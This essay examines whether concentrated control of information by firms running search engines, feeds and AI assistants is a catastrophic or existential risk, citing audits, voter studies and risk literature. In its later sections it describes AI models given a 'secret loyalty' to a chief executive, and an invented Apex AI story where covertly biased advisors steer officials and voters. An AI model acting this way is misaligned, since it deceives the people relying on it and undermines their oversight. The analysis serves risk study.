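# Concentrated control of information by technology firms as a catastrophic or existential risk

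## Controlling access to information, and the grades of risk

Information access means the ways people find information through systems that select it for them, chiefly search engines, recommendation feeds and AI assistants such as ChatGPT. A few firms, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, run the systems through which much of the public now learns about the world. Researchers, regulators and philosophers disagree about how much harm this control could cause. Some see it as a matter for competition law, while others count it among the dangers that could permanently ruin humanity's future. To judge between these views, readers need to know what such a firm can do to the information people receive, and what separates a large harm from a catastrophic or existential one.

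The term "information access system" comes from computer science. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) applied it to any software through which people get what they need from a store of documents or items. This grouped search engines with recommender systems, which separate research communities had studied. In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) add chatbots but leave out social media because they consider its main purpose to be interaction between people. That exclusion is sensible in a study of retrieval but less so in a study of power, because recommenders choose most of what appears in social media feeds. This section therefore includes feeds. A gatekeeper is a firm whose system determines what many people see, in what order and in what words.

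### Ranking, removing and writing

A gatekeeper can rank pages and posts, or remove them by deleting an item, muting its author or dropping a site from the index. With AI assistants, it can also write the answer itself. Newspaper editors have always done all three. For most of their history, search engines ranked and removed pages but left users to read them for themselves.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that firms cannot avoid using these powers. They handle so much material that they must build choices into their software, and people disagree too deeply about what matters for any choice to be neutral. As assistants replace lists of links, he expects them to "select, distil, and narrate information for us". He measures power by how strongly a firm can affect one person, how much of that person's life it reaches, and how many people it reaches at once.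 A firm may have very little power over any single voter but a good deal over an evenly divided electorate.

### What does this ballot measure do?

In November 2024 Californians voted on Proposition 33, which would have repealed a state housing law and let cities impose rent control on single-family homes and new buildings. The official voter guide ran to 144 pages, with four or five pages on each proposition. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, found that 54% of the Californians who said they had received the guide also said they usually or always read it. A voter might instead ask an AI system what the measure does.

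On a classic search page, the firm chooses the order of the links to the state's own analysis, a landlords' association, a tenants' union and a newspaper editorial, but the voter still decides which to open. Google now often places a written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links. This gives the firm further choices, including whether to show a summary at all. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over forty days in March and April 2026. Summaries appeared for 13.7% of all searches, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 7.5% of those about politics. Google says that it holds summaries back on sensitive topics, but it does not publish the criteria, and summaries appeared for 26.6% of health searches.

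*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports a summary for 93.8% of its political searches. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result because its searches were all full-sentence questions about what a named U.S. politician was known for, while theirs were trending searches, mostly keywords. A voter who types "prop 33" may well get a different kind of page from one who types out the whole question, and neither can look up the rules that determine this.

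Google also chooses the sources that the summary cites. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the cited domains were absent from the first page of results for the same search. The cited sites were on average more credible than the first-page ones (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the difference is not evidence of manipulation. But it does mean that Google selects sources separately from ranking results, and outsiders can study that selection only by running thousands of searches. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) concluded that the content of the answers and the sources on display need separate checks.

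The firm can also withdraw the written answer. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes a test of how Google handled common voter questions about registration, polling places and candidates. On or around 2 February 2026, midway through the test, lists of links began to replace the summaries. Earlier responses had averaged about 225 words, and 55.6% of them had mentioned an official state election site. None of the links-only responses did, although the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Spot checks on other topics still produced summaries. The motive is unclear. States United asked Google's AI about it, but a chatbot's account of its maker's reasons is weak evidence. The researchers did not ask about ballot measures, so the test does not show how Google would have handled a question about Proposition 33.

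A voter sees posts in a feed without asking for them, and whether Proposition 33 appears depends on how a recommender scores a post about it against everything else available. The platform's engineers decide what the score should track, and they tend to pick something they can measure, such as engagement, which Lazar points out may be a poor proxy for what matters. Ranking a post too low for anyone to reach has much the same effect as removing it. The firm also writes the rules on removal and can change them. In early 2025, Meta changed its policy on hateful conduct and announced the end of third-party fact-checking in the United States. Hancock (2025), in *Tech Oligarchy Imperils Democratic Information Flows*, cites this as a case where a platform's response to politics in one country altered what people elsewhere could see.

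An assistant may give the voter a single answer instead of a list of results. The firm can then shape that answer through the training data, the rules about what to refuse, whether the assistant searches the web and which sites it uses, and the wording. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, describe the language model as coming between the user and the search results. The model takes over the task of judging whether a source is relevant and trustworthy, and they suspect that few users click through to check.

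Ash and colleagues built a chatbot that answered questions from the official voter guide, and randomly gave 1,463 Californians either the chatbot or the guide itself. People with the chatbot did 18% better on questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, and were about half as likely to be highly confident of a wrong answer. A week later, without either tool, the two groups scored the same. The chatbot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. Its short-lived benefit depended on using the guide as the source, a decision the voters had no part in. The chatbot would have looked much the same to them if it had drawn on one campaign's leaflets instead.

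Companies also set rules for what their commercial assistants refuse to answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and Claude went through the races and recommended a candidate for mayor. Anthropic says it wants balanced answers that help people "reach their own conclusions". The voter supplied the slant herself, but the company had decided which version of her question Claude would answer.

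### The layers underneath

Each of these services depends on others. An assistant is an app that uses a model, which runs on specialised chips in a data centre that may belong to a cloud company. People in the industry call these layers a stack. Ash and colleagues, for example, controlled the voter-guide chatbot's app and source text, but the model was OpenAI's and ran on Microsoft's cloud. If OpenAI had tightened its rules on political questions, or Microsoft had closed the account, the researchers would have had to accept the decision or rebuild the chatbot elsewhere.

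Control at one layer can carry over to another through this kind of dependence, and also through cost. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich describe a "compute and data moat" in which large companies are among the only institutions with the resources to develop and deploy these models. A firm already rich in computing power and data therefore starts ahead in assistants as well. A firm can also tie one service to another. Google put its summaries into a search engine people already used, so it did not have to persuade anyone to try a new product. During the period Xu and colleagues studied, publishers could keep their pages out of the summaries only by using controls that also affected their treatment in ordinary search. One removed a page from Google's results altogether, and another removed the preview text beneath its link.

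Control lower down is blunter, though. A chipmaker can refuse to sell and a cloud company can cut off a customer, but neither can easily reword an answer about rent control. Hancock gives the example of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. Musk said in 2023 that he had declined a Ukrainian request to activate it as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. That decision was about whether people there could get online at all, and it gave him no say over what they would have read. A firm that owns several layers may have both kinds of control. How concentrated each layer is today is a separate, empirical question.

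### From ordinary harm to existential catastrophe

Much of the harm that people attribute to gatekeepers is commercial, and competition authorities exist to deal with it. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Publishers that depend on advertising lose money when fewer people click through to their sites, while Google's own advertisements stay on the page.

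Political harm is a different kind of harm. A gatekeeper might bury a scandal, favour one party, or give in to a government that wants its critics hidden. Such harm can be grave and still be ordinary, in the sense that elections, courts and rival outlets remain as means of correcting it. Lazar adds that such power is open to objection even when its holders use it well, because the people subject to it never authorised it.

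Catastrophic risk ranks above these. It is the risk of very large harm, often worldwide, from which humanity could still recover. Usage and legal definitions vary. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, noted that some specialists used the term only for events that kill a substantial fraction of the world's population without causing extinction, whereas his own organisation, the funder then called the Open Philanthropy Project, used it for anything bad enough to worsen humanity's long-run course. He avoided the standard labels because which one fits depends on consequences that are very hard to predict. Civilisation has almost no experience of losing hundreds of millions of people at once, and although he thought recovery more likely than not, he would not assume it.

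Discussions of existential risk usually start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012; published in *Global Policy* in 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom sorts risks by scope, from a single person up to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable through endurable to crushing. Only risks at the far end of both scales are existential. Probability is a third variable, but it is not part of the definition, so an existential risk can be very unlikely.

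Permanence distinguishes an existential catastrophe from lesser ones. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit saw the biggest gap between the two wars, whereas most people see it between peace and the first war. His reason was that humanity could recover from the first war and still have a very long history ahead. By the same reasoning, an outcome that kills nobody can be an existential catastrophe. One of Bostrom's classes is a future in which humanity reaches the height of its technological powers in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", where "irremediably" means that no one can feasibly fix it afterwards. Another is permanent stagnation, for example under a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

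The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk is the most widely used today. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' summary of his book *The precipice*, an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Ord (2020) describes the dystopia as a world with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gave the example of "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has taken global power and enslaved people. He granted that this might still sound technologically impossible.

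Control of information could therefore be an existential risk without causing extinction, but the standard is still high. If one firm misled most of the world for ten years, and wars and famines followed that better-informed people would have prevented, that would be a catastrophe under these definitions. It would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never afterwards escape the firm's control or repair the damage.

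There is also an indirect route. A risk factor, in Ord's sense, is a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. To measure it, take the total risk over the coming century and subtract what the risk would be if the factor were absent. In 80,000 Hours' *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast episode, Ord works this through for war between great powers. He puts the total at one in six and guesses that ruling out such a war would remove about a tenth of it:

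1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or a little under two percentage points.

By Ord's own rough estimates, great-power war is a bigger concern than asteroids, which could end humanity directly but whose risk he puts at far below 1% for the century. Risk factors overlap, so their contributions need not add up to the total. Ord calls the idea of a risk factor dangerous as well as useful, because almost anything society already cares about, including education, has some bearing on existential risk, and people can use the label to justify work they wanted to do anyway. His warning also applies to control of information. Calling it a risk factor is a weaker claim than calling it an existential risk, and the label is little help in judging its importance without an estimate of how much it adds to the risk.

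There are four competing views of how serious a risk concentrated control of information is. The first is that it is a risk factor, because it damages epistemic security (a society's ability to produce, share and act on reliable information) and leaves people less able to deal with other dangers. The second is that it could help a very small group gain power over all the important decisions about the future and keep that power permanently. The third is that a public that depends on a few firms for what it knows has lost the ability to govern itself, and that this loss is itself the catastrophe. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that it is a familiar market and political harm that competition law, media regulation and elections can put right.

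## The view that concentrated control leaves society less able to meet other dangers

Some researchers who study catastrophic risk think that societies get through pandemics, wars and financial panics partly because people can find out what is happening and act together, and that whatever weakens this ability makes every other danger worse. Control of information by a few firms would then be a risk factor in Ord's sense, rather than a direct cause of catastrophe, but only if damaged public knowledge raises the chance of disaster and concentrated control does some of the damage. Researchers have written a good deal about the first condition and much less about the second.

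### The rising threshold

Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on technology policy, makes the general case most directly in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023). She argues that epistemic security should be one of the priorities of people who work on global catastrophic risk (GCR), because the level of it that a society needs to prepare for and respond to crises is rising. A society that stays as well informed as it is today can therefore fall below the level it needs. She does not base this argument on public knowledge being in an especially bad state, or on an expectation that the threats to it will get much worse.

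Vaccination illustrates this, though the numbers are not Seger's. If a vaccine blocks transmission completely, the share of people who must take it to stop an outbreak is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. That share is 67% for R = 3 and 90% for R = 10. A country where 75% of people trust the health authorities enough to get vaccinated would stop the less contagious disease but not the other, even though its public and media are the same in both cases.

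The argument can hold even if no firm has done anything wrong. A search engine that answers one in twenty health questions badly may be tolerable in an ordinary year but dangerous during an epidemic. The argument assumes that future dangers will be harder to coordinate against than past ones, and anyone who doubts that can reject it.

Seger divides epistemic security into the accessibility of information, the safety of the information environment, and people's sensitivity to what they receive, according to *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's summary of the conference where she presented the paper. In *Exploring epistemic security*, a December 2022 article for a security magazine, she wrote that good information has never been easier to make available, and that the world is more secure than ever in this respect. But people struggle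 to tell it apart from bad information. She imagines someone who receives an emergency text message about a likely nuclear strike on the nearest city and first thinks that it could well be a fake.

She describes several ways this could undermine the response to a crisis. People who receive conflicting information tend to reach conflicting conclusions, so they do not act together. If they stop trusting experts, the authorities lose their main channel for giving instructions. A disinformation campaign about one danger can also distract decision-makers from another. People can also panic when there is no crisis. In 2017, two men shouting on an underground platform set off a stampede among Christmas shoppers at Oxford Circus in London, and false Twitter reports of gunshots contributed to it.

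### Four invented crises

Seger has since tried to work out in more detail how such failures would unfold. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) describes a project in which Demos, a British think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security brought together 30 experts in September 2025. The experts developed four hypothetical crises, mapped how the people and institutions in each would affect one another, and added possible remedies to the maps. The methods come from national-security planning, a framing that some sceptics distrust.

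One of the four is a run on British banks, which Seger (2026) describes in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*. Hostile states spread exaggerated, half-true stories about the banks over a long period. Small but real thefts from accounts then come to light, and the campaign presents them as evidence of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the alarm. Customers move their money faster than the banks' systems can handle, and when one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, the public takes this as confirmation that the banking system is collapsing.

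This has happened on a small scale. In 2019 a false rumour on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. The rumour was believable because the bank's share price had been falling. Seger also cites the 2024 Southport riots, when officials were slow to release information about an act of violence, and made-up stories about the perpetrator's identity spread in the meantime.

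Both cases support the link between bad information and worse crises, but neither came close to a catastrophe, and gatekeepers played little part in them. Meta owns WhatsApp, but customers passed the Metro Bank rumour to each other in private messages that Meta did not rank. Social media helped the Southport stories spread, though the original gap in information came from official silence.

Only one of the four crises is about concentrated control. In it, a foreign technology superpower uses other countries' dependence on its digital infrastructure as political leverage and cripples essential services. The harm comes from cutting off services, a blunt form of control that companies lower down the stack have, and has little to do with what people read. In a much milder dispute in January 2026, the British government pressed X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from generating sexual deepfakes in the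 UK. X gave way, but WiredGov's *Tech Dependencies Undermine UK National Security* (2026) treats the episode as a warning because Elon Musk accused the British regulator of suppressing free speech and hostile rhetoric followed from the US.

Scenarios like these can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how likely it is. Seger points out that earlier exercises anticipated the communication failures of the Covid-19 pandemic, and distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), a newsletter, describes a 2018 scenario about a global outbreak with speculation over its origin and a lot of disinformation. This counts in the method's favour, but it is hard to know how much to trust the method without a count of the scenarios that never came true.

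### Routes to pandemics, climate change and nuclear war

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, trace routes from systems already in use to the dangers on Ord's list. They start with search engines and social media, which earn advertising money by holding people's attention. Their software therefore favours whatever holds it, often emotional or angry material. They think this polarises people and makes them easier to mislead, so that elected politicians become less willing to compromise and legislatures find it harder to pass laws against any large danger.

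The argument is most convincing for pandemics. A government needs people to quarantine, wear masks and get vaccinated, and people who believe a conspiracy theory about the disease are less likely to do so. Climate change is a similar but slower case. The public and politicians have to agree that there is a danger and decide what to do about it, and climate policy has a long history of disinformation, often from those who do the most damage to the climate.

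The case that concentrated control raises the risk of nuclear war is weaker. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen list nuclear war among the dangers that public action can affect, but their discussion of nuclear weapons covers arms races and cybersecurity. Their diagram of causes has lines from social media to biological and environmental risks, but none directly to nuclear war. The case therefore rests on the general claim that a polarised government handles every problem worse.

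In February 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the parties reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also worry that corporations with this much bargaining power can weaken political decision-making, including decisions about existential risks. This argument is about concentration, since few people would have cared if a small platform had threatened to leave. However, it concerns a firm's power over a government, so it would also apply to a dominant bank or oil company.

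Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities, and they say that any ranking of causes based on their diagram would be speculative. They also mostly leave aside AI's benefits. So even someone who accepts every route cannot tell from their work whether these systems raise or lower the total risk.

### An illustration with numbers

An invented example shows what an estimate would have to contain. Suppose that a severe pandemic has a 10% chance of striking in a given decade, and that if it does, there is a 10% chance that the response fails and civilisation never recovers. The existential risk from this hazard is then

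0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1% per decade.

Now suppose that public knowledge gets worse. More people ignore good advice, governments act later, and the chance of a failed response rises to 15%:

0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, or 1.5% per decade.

The decline in public knowledge adds half a percentage point of risk per decade, although it can cause this kind of harm only through a pandemic. If the rates stayed the same for a century, the total risk would be 14.0% instead of 9.6%.

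The result depends heavily on what "fails" means. If the survivors of a failed response could rebuild, the same calculation would give the risk of a catastrophe, and the existential risk would be smaller.

The half-point also covers the whole decline in public knowledge, whoever caused it. If concentrated control were responsible for a fifth of that decline, it would account for a tenth of a percentage point. Seger does not estimate this share, and neither do Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. It could be negative if large gatekeepers do more to contain falsehoods than to spread them.

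### Harms that build up

In this example, one large event does the damage and bad information makes it worse. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks a catastrophe could also build up from smaller harms. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, usually the act of a superintelligent system. She attributes this view to Bostrom and to Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Under the accumulative hypothesis, lesser disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

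In her illustration, set in 2040, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, causing a blackout that a society in better shape might have got through. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful and divided to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to coordinate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

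Concentration plays only a small part in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where falsehoods come from many sources. A handful of technology conglomerates control the most capable AI, but Kasirzadeh mentions this as a cause of inequality, with the richest 0.1% controlling over 70% of the world's wealth.

One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly Covid-19 turned from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. That explains how a collapse could spread everywhere but not why it would be permanent, and Covid-19 is an awkward example because societies recovered from it. Her hypothesis is easier to accept as an account of catastrophic risk than of existential risk, and she allows for this weaker reading.

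The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, which would make the hypothesis impractical for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it leads researchers to look for warning signs and critical thresholds, and she proposes computer simulations to test her account. But she leaves finding those thresholds to other work. Until they are found, almost any series of harmful events will seem to fit the hypothesis.

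The philosopher Adam Bales breaks a related argument into parts that are easier to check. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims:

1. **Harms.** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentration of wealth and power.
2. **Interaction.** Together, these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
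3. **Catastrophe.** The combined damage will be enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales supports the interaction claim by describing how some harms could make a society less able to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, while wealthy people who can buy protection have less reason to look for solutions. Disinformation can leave people ignorant and unable to agree on what the problem is.

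In the pandemic example, suppose that the chance of a pandemic and the chance of a failed response are each 10%, so the chance of both is 1%. If disinformation raises the chance of a failed response to 15%, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the combined risk. If easier access to biological weapons raises the chance of a pandemic to 12%, it adds 0.2 points. Together they raise the combined risk to 1.8%, an increase of 0.8 points, which is only slightly more than the 0.7 points they add separately. For the whole to be much worse than the sum of its parts, the harms have to reinforce each other. Bales suggests one such loop, in which disinformation disrupts society and raises unemployment, unemployment alienates people, and alienated people become more susceptible to disinformation.

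He then describes three ways this could end in existential catastrophe: extreme power concentration, a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems, and a takeover by AI. Only a footnote mentions the risk-factor route, in which a weakened society is more vulnerable to pandemics or nuclear war.

Bales treats companies only briefly. His discussion of concentrated wealth and power focuses on individuals and nations, and he later mentions monopolistic corporations as one form that extreme power concentration could take. But he also argues that disinformation and a weaker capacity to coordinate might make it harder for institutions to stop power from concentrating, for example through anti-monopoly policies. If he is right, these problems could protect a dominant platform from regulation, even if the platform did not contribute to the disinformation. Voters who cannot agree on what the platform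 is doing are unlikely to push for a law that breaks it up.

Bales wants to show only that his scenario is plausible enough to examine. He compares his work to NASA's studies of how a space mission could fail, and he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. He also grants that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, which is a reason for caution about the part of his model most relevant here.

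### One gatekeeper or many sources of falsehood

Much of the harm described in these arguments would continue without a monopoly. *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies*, a 2020 report by Seger and colleagues, lists competition for scarce attention, insular communities, and technologies that make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. None of these requires a dominant firm. If a regulator split one large feed into five, troll campaigns and deepfakes would continue. If all five feeds sold advertising, each would still have a reason to promote whatever held people's attention, and they might compete for it harder than before.

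Concentration also makes many people wrong at the same time. If most of a country uses one assistant, a mistake in its answers reaches most of the country. Google, for example, changed the answers that voters received when it began to replace its written summaries with links on voting questions.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh connects types of risk to who holds control in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a response to an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. She adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. She attributes decisive risks to agents with centralised control over a means of destruction, such as nuclear weapons, and accumulative risks, which she calls aggregative, to the spread of AI through institutions that grow interconnected but stay fairly decentralised. Her model for accumulative risk is a financial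 crisis, which no single powerful bank brings about. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, and because they could borrow from each other when they ran short, the system seemed sound until it reached a tipping point.

By this account, a single firm that controls what everyone reads looks more like a decisive risk than an accumulative one. The accumulative hypothesis fits better where separate institutions come to rely on the same few systems. For example, newspapers, schools and hospitals that all use one company's assistant are no longer independent checks on one another, even though they remain separate organisations.

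Vredenburgh also explains why a problem like this might go uncorrected. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. If they apply it to one new AI system at a time, they will probably approve each one, since each adds very little risk and brings clear benefits. They may well decide on caution if they assess all the systems together. The principle does not specify which approach to take. Competition authorities could face the same difficulty with gatekeepers, approving each acquisition on reasonable grounds until two companies supply most of what the public reads. Vredenburgh's remedy for accumulative risk is to monitor and test the resilience of the whole system, as central banks have done with stress tests since the financial crisis.

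There is a case, though, for having one gatekeeper that everyone trusts. In Seger's account, failures of coordination start with conflicting information, and people who all use the same source receive less of it. Demos wants online platforms to have crisis protocols, and *Epistemic security*, a policy guide from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), recommends protocols that put verified information first. Such protocols are easier to arrange with a few large platforms than with hundreds of small ones. But the guide also calls for plural media, because they help societies detect and correct threats.

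Another invented example shows when each piece of advice is right. Suppose that each source is correct in a crisis 80% of the time and that people do what their source recommends. Everyone in one country uses the same source, while people in another are split equally among five sources that make mistakes independently. On average, a fifth of the people in each country are misled, but the chance of a failed response can be very different.

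| The response fails if... | One shared source | Five independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| more than half the public is misled | 20% | 6% |
| more than a tenth of the public is misled | 20% | 67% |

A country with five sources is safer than a country with one when only a majority of people must act correctly, because three of the five sources would have to be wrong at once. When almost everyone must act correctly, as with a very contagious disease, one bad source out of five can ruin the response, and the country with a single source does better. This complicates the use of Seger's threshold argument against concentration, because if coming dangers demand more coordination than past ones did, more of them may be of the kind where a shared source helps.

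However, the example favours the single source by assuming that it would be as accurate as five competing ones, even with no rival to expose its mistakes. It also leaves out how the source learns what is happening. Early knowledge of an emergency is scattered among doctors, engineers and local officials, and a system that is good at sending out instructions may be bad at picking up reports that contradict them. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2022) focuses on this side of the problem and argues that better information infrastructure could help groups solve problems together in a crisis. Finally, the example assumes that every mistake is accidental. An owner or government that captured the only source could deliberately use it to spread false information, and would have most reason to do so when it had caused the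 crisis itself.

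## The view that control of information could help a few people gain permanent power

People who want more power than the public would willingly give them have good reason to keep the public from noticing. Some researchers therefore see control of information as one way a very small group could come to make all the important decisions about the future, a situation they call extreme power concentration. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this case in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

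The world is a long way from such concentrated power today. When Hadshar wrote, Walmart had the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6% of world GDP. She thinks AI could make greater concentration possible because large projects have always needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Workers can quit and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a leader can attempt. A small group with millions of AI workers would have far fewer people to persuade.

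### Three routes that feed each other

Hadshar describes three routes to extreme power concentration and worries most about combinations of them. One is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. A head of state might order engineers to train military AI to obey one person instead of the law. Or a company might give its models a secret loyalty, so that they appear to work normally but serve its chief executive. If armies and ministries bought those models, the executive could later turn them against the government.

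Information matters even in a coup. In 1967, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a small force can win if it convinces everyone else that it has already won. A plotter who controlled the news would therefore need fewer soldiers or drones.

Economic forces could concentrate power without a coup. Governments rely largely on taxes from working people, which gives them a selfish reason to keep those people healthy and content. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. Hadshar compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of states that depend on oil or diamonds to exploit their citizens. Norway is an encouraging exception, perhaps because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But by Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with 70% in the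 Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, so Norway's institutions may never have faced that degree of dependence.

The remaining route is epistemic interference, which means eroding, deliberately or not, people's ability to see what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest. Most people would lose out from a power grab or from becoming economically irrelevant, and would presumably resist if they saw either coming. Each route also makes the others easier, because whoever seizes a government controls what it publishes, wealth buys political influence, and a confused public is slow to object.

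### How people could lose track of events

Hadshar tentatively lists four factors that could cause epistemic interference:

- **Secrecy.** AI companies and governments have reasons to hide what they are doing, especially if they are seeking power. They may also have honest reasons, since it can be hard to describe what a system can do without giving away sensitive details.
- **Speed.** If AI progress outpaces human understanding, the people with the best AI and the most computing power may be the only ones who can follow events and act on them.
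- **Biased AI advisors.** As people come to depend on assistants, advice that slightly favours the assistant's maker could shift the beliefs of a whole population. The company might have trained the bias in deliberately, or it might have failed to notice it.
- **Persuasion campaigns.** A company could use AI to lobby each member of Congress individually, with offers of money and help with re-election. Hadshar says it is unclear how well this would work.

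Of these problems, only biased advisors directly involve a gatekeeper. Secrecy and speed could confuse people just as much even if a hundred firms ran search engines and assistants, and anyone with enough computing power could run a persuasion campaign. But a dominant gatekeeper could make the other problems worse, for example by burying reports about a secret project.

People might also refuse to believe what an assistant says about its own maker. Hadshar worries more about an assistant that is slightly biased but useful enough to keep than about a blatantly untrustworthy one, which she agrees could do little damage because people would stop using it. She also thinks journalists and judges may matter more than the general public as checks on power, and that they will need AI to keep up with the volume of new material. Some owners have already pushed assistants towards their own politics,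 and she cites Grok as an overt example.

AI could instead leave people better informed, since it makes facts much easier to check. Hadshar expects some of this to happen. But she worries that governments and large companies, with better models and more data than anyone else, would improve faster. The public could then know more than it does today and still be unable to tell what the most powerful organisations were doing.

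### The story of Apex AI

Hadshar illustrates the combined routes with an invented story. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its models start to improve very rapidly. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisors.

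By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China overtake the US and cause an economic collapse. The council's AI runs on Apex's technology and subtly favours Apex in a way that less advanced models cannot detect. Citizens ask their own assistants, which argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest, and the proposal fails.

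By 2035, news analysis, government briefings and AI advice pass through systems that the two companies' executives control. Nothing people read seems to give them much reason to worry. The executives could seize the council outright but do not need to.

The merger shows how several checks can fail together. The president, the council's officials and the voters have different interests, but they all consult systems from the two companies that want to merge. Competition between the companies' assistants doesn't help, because both companies want the same answer on this question. An assistant from a third company might have helped, as might an economic forecast made without Apex's technology.

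However, Apex was powerful before it controlled what the public read. It got its council seats because it led in AI research, and automation made the government dependent on AI companies for revenue. Control of information then helped keep the president and the voters from reversing these gains. The story plausibly explains how a dominant AI company could protect its position, but it gives much less reason to think that a company could reach that position by running a search engine or a social network.

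### An early point of no return

Hadshar writes that epistemic interference alone "probably won't lead" to extreme power concentration, although it could contribute. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing the article, she adds that she found "surprisingly little analysis" of how such interference would happen, how much it would matter or how to stop it. But she thinks it might have an "early-ish point of no return", because people who cannot make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too.

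These statements are compatible. A broken smoke alarm does not start a fire, but it can keep people from putting one out in time. If Hadshar is right, damage to public knowledge could settle the outcome years before anyone seized a government. But she does not say where the point of no return would lie or how people could recognise it. Soviet history also gives some grounds for doubt, since the government controlled the press for decades and still fell, though only after it had loosened censorship.

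Hadshar thinks control of information would matter more if AI advanced slowly, because turning influence over the public into power takes time. A company whose AI leapt far ahead within months might not need that influence. Her colleague Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, puts more weight on power grabs and less on information than she does.

Few people have studied this risk. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a forum post from a researcher at EuroSafeAI, estimates that perhaps a dozen people work on it full time. Some of them also comment on each other's work. Hadshar, for example, thanks Davidson, Bales (whose polycrisis model includes extreme power concentration as one possible ending), and two of the researchers who developed the idea of gradual disempowerment. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same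 view separately.

### Why such power might last

Dictatorships have so far been temporary, but some people argue that AI could make one permanent by removing the things that brought down earlier regimes. This would be a form of lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that the people living under it can no longer change.

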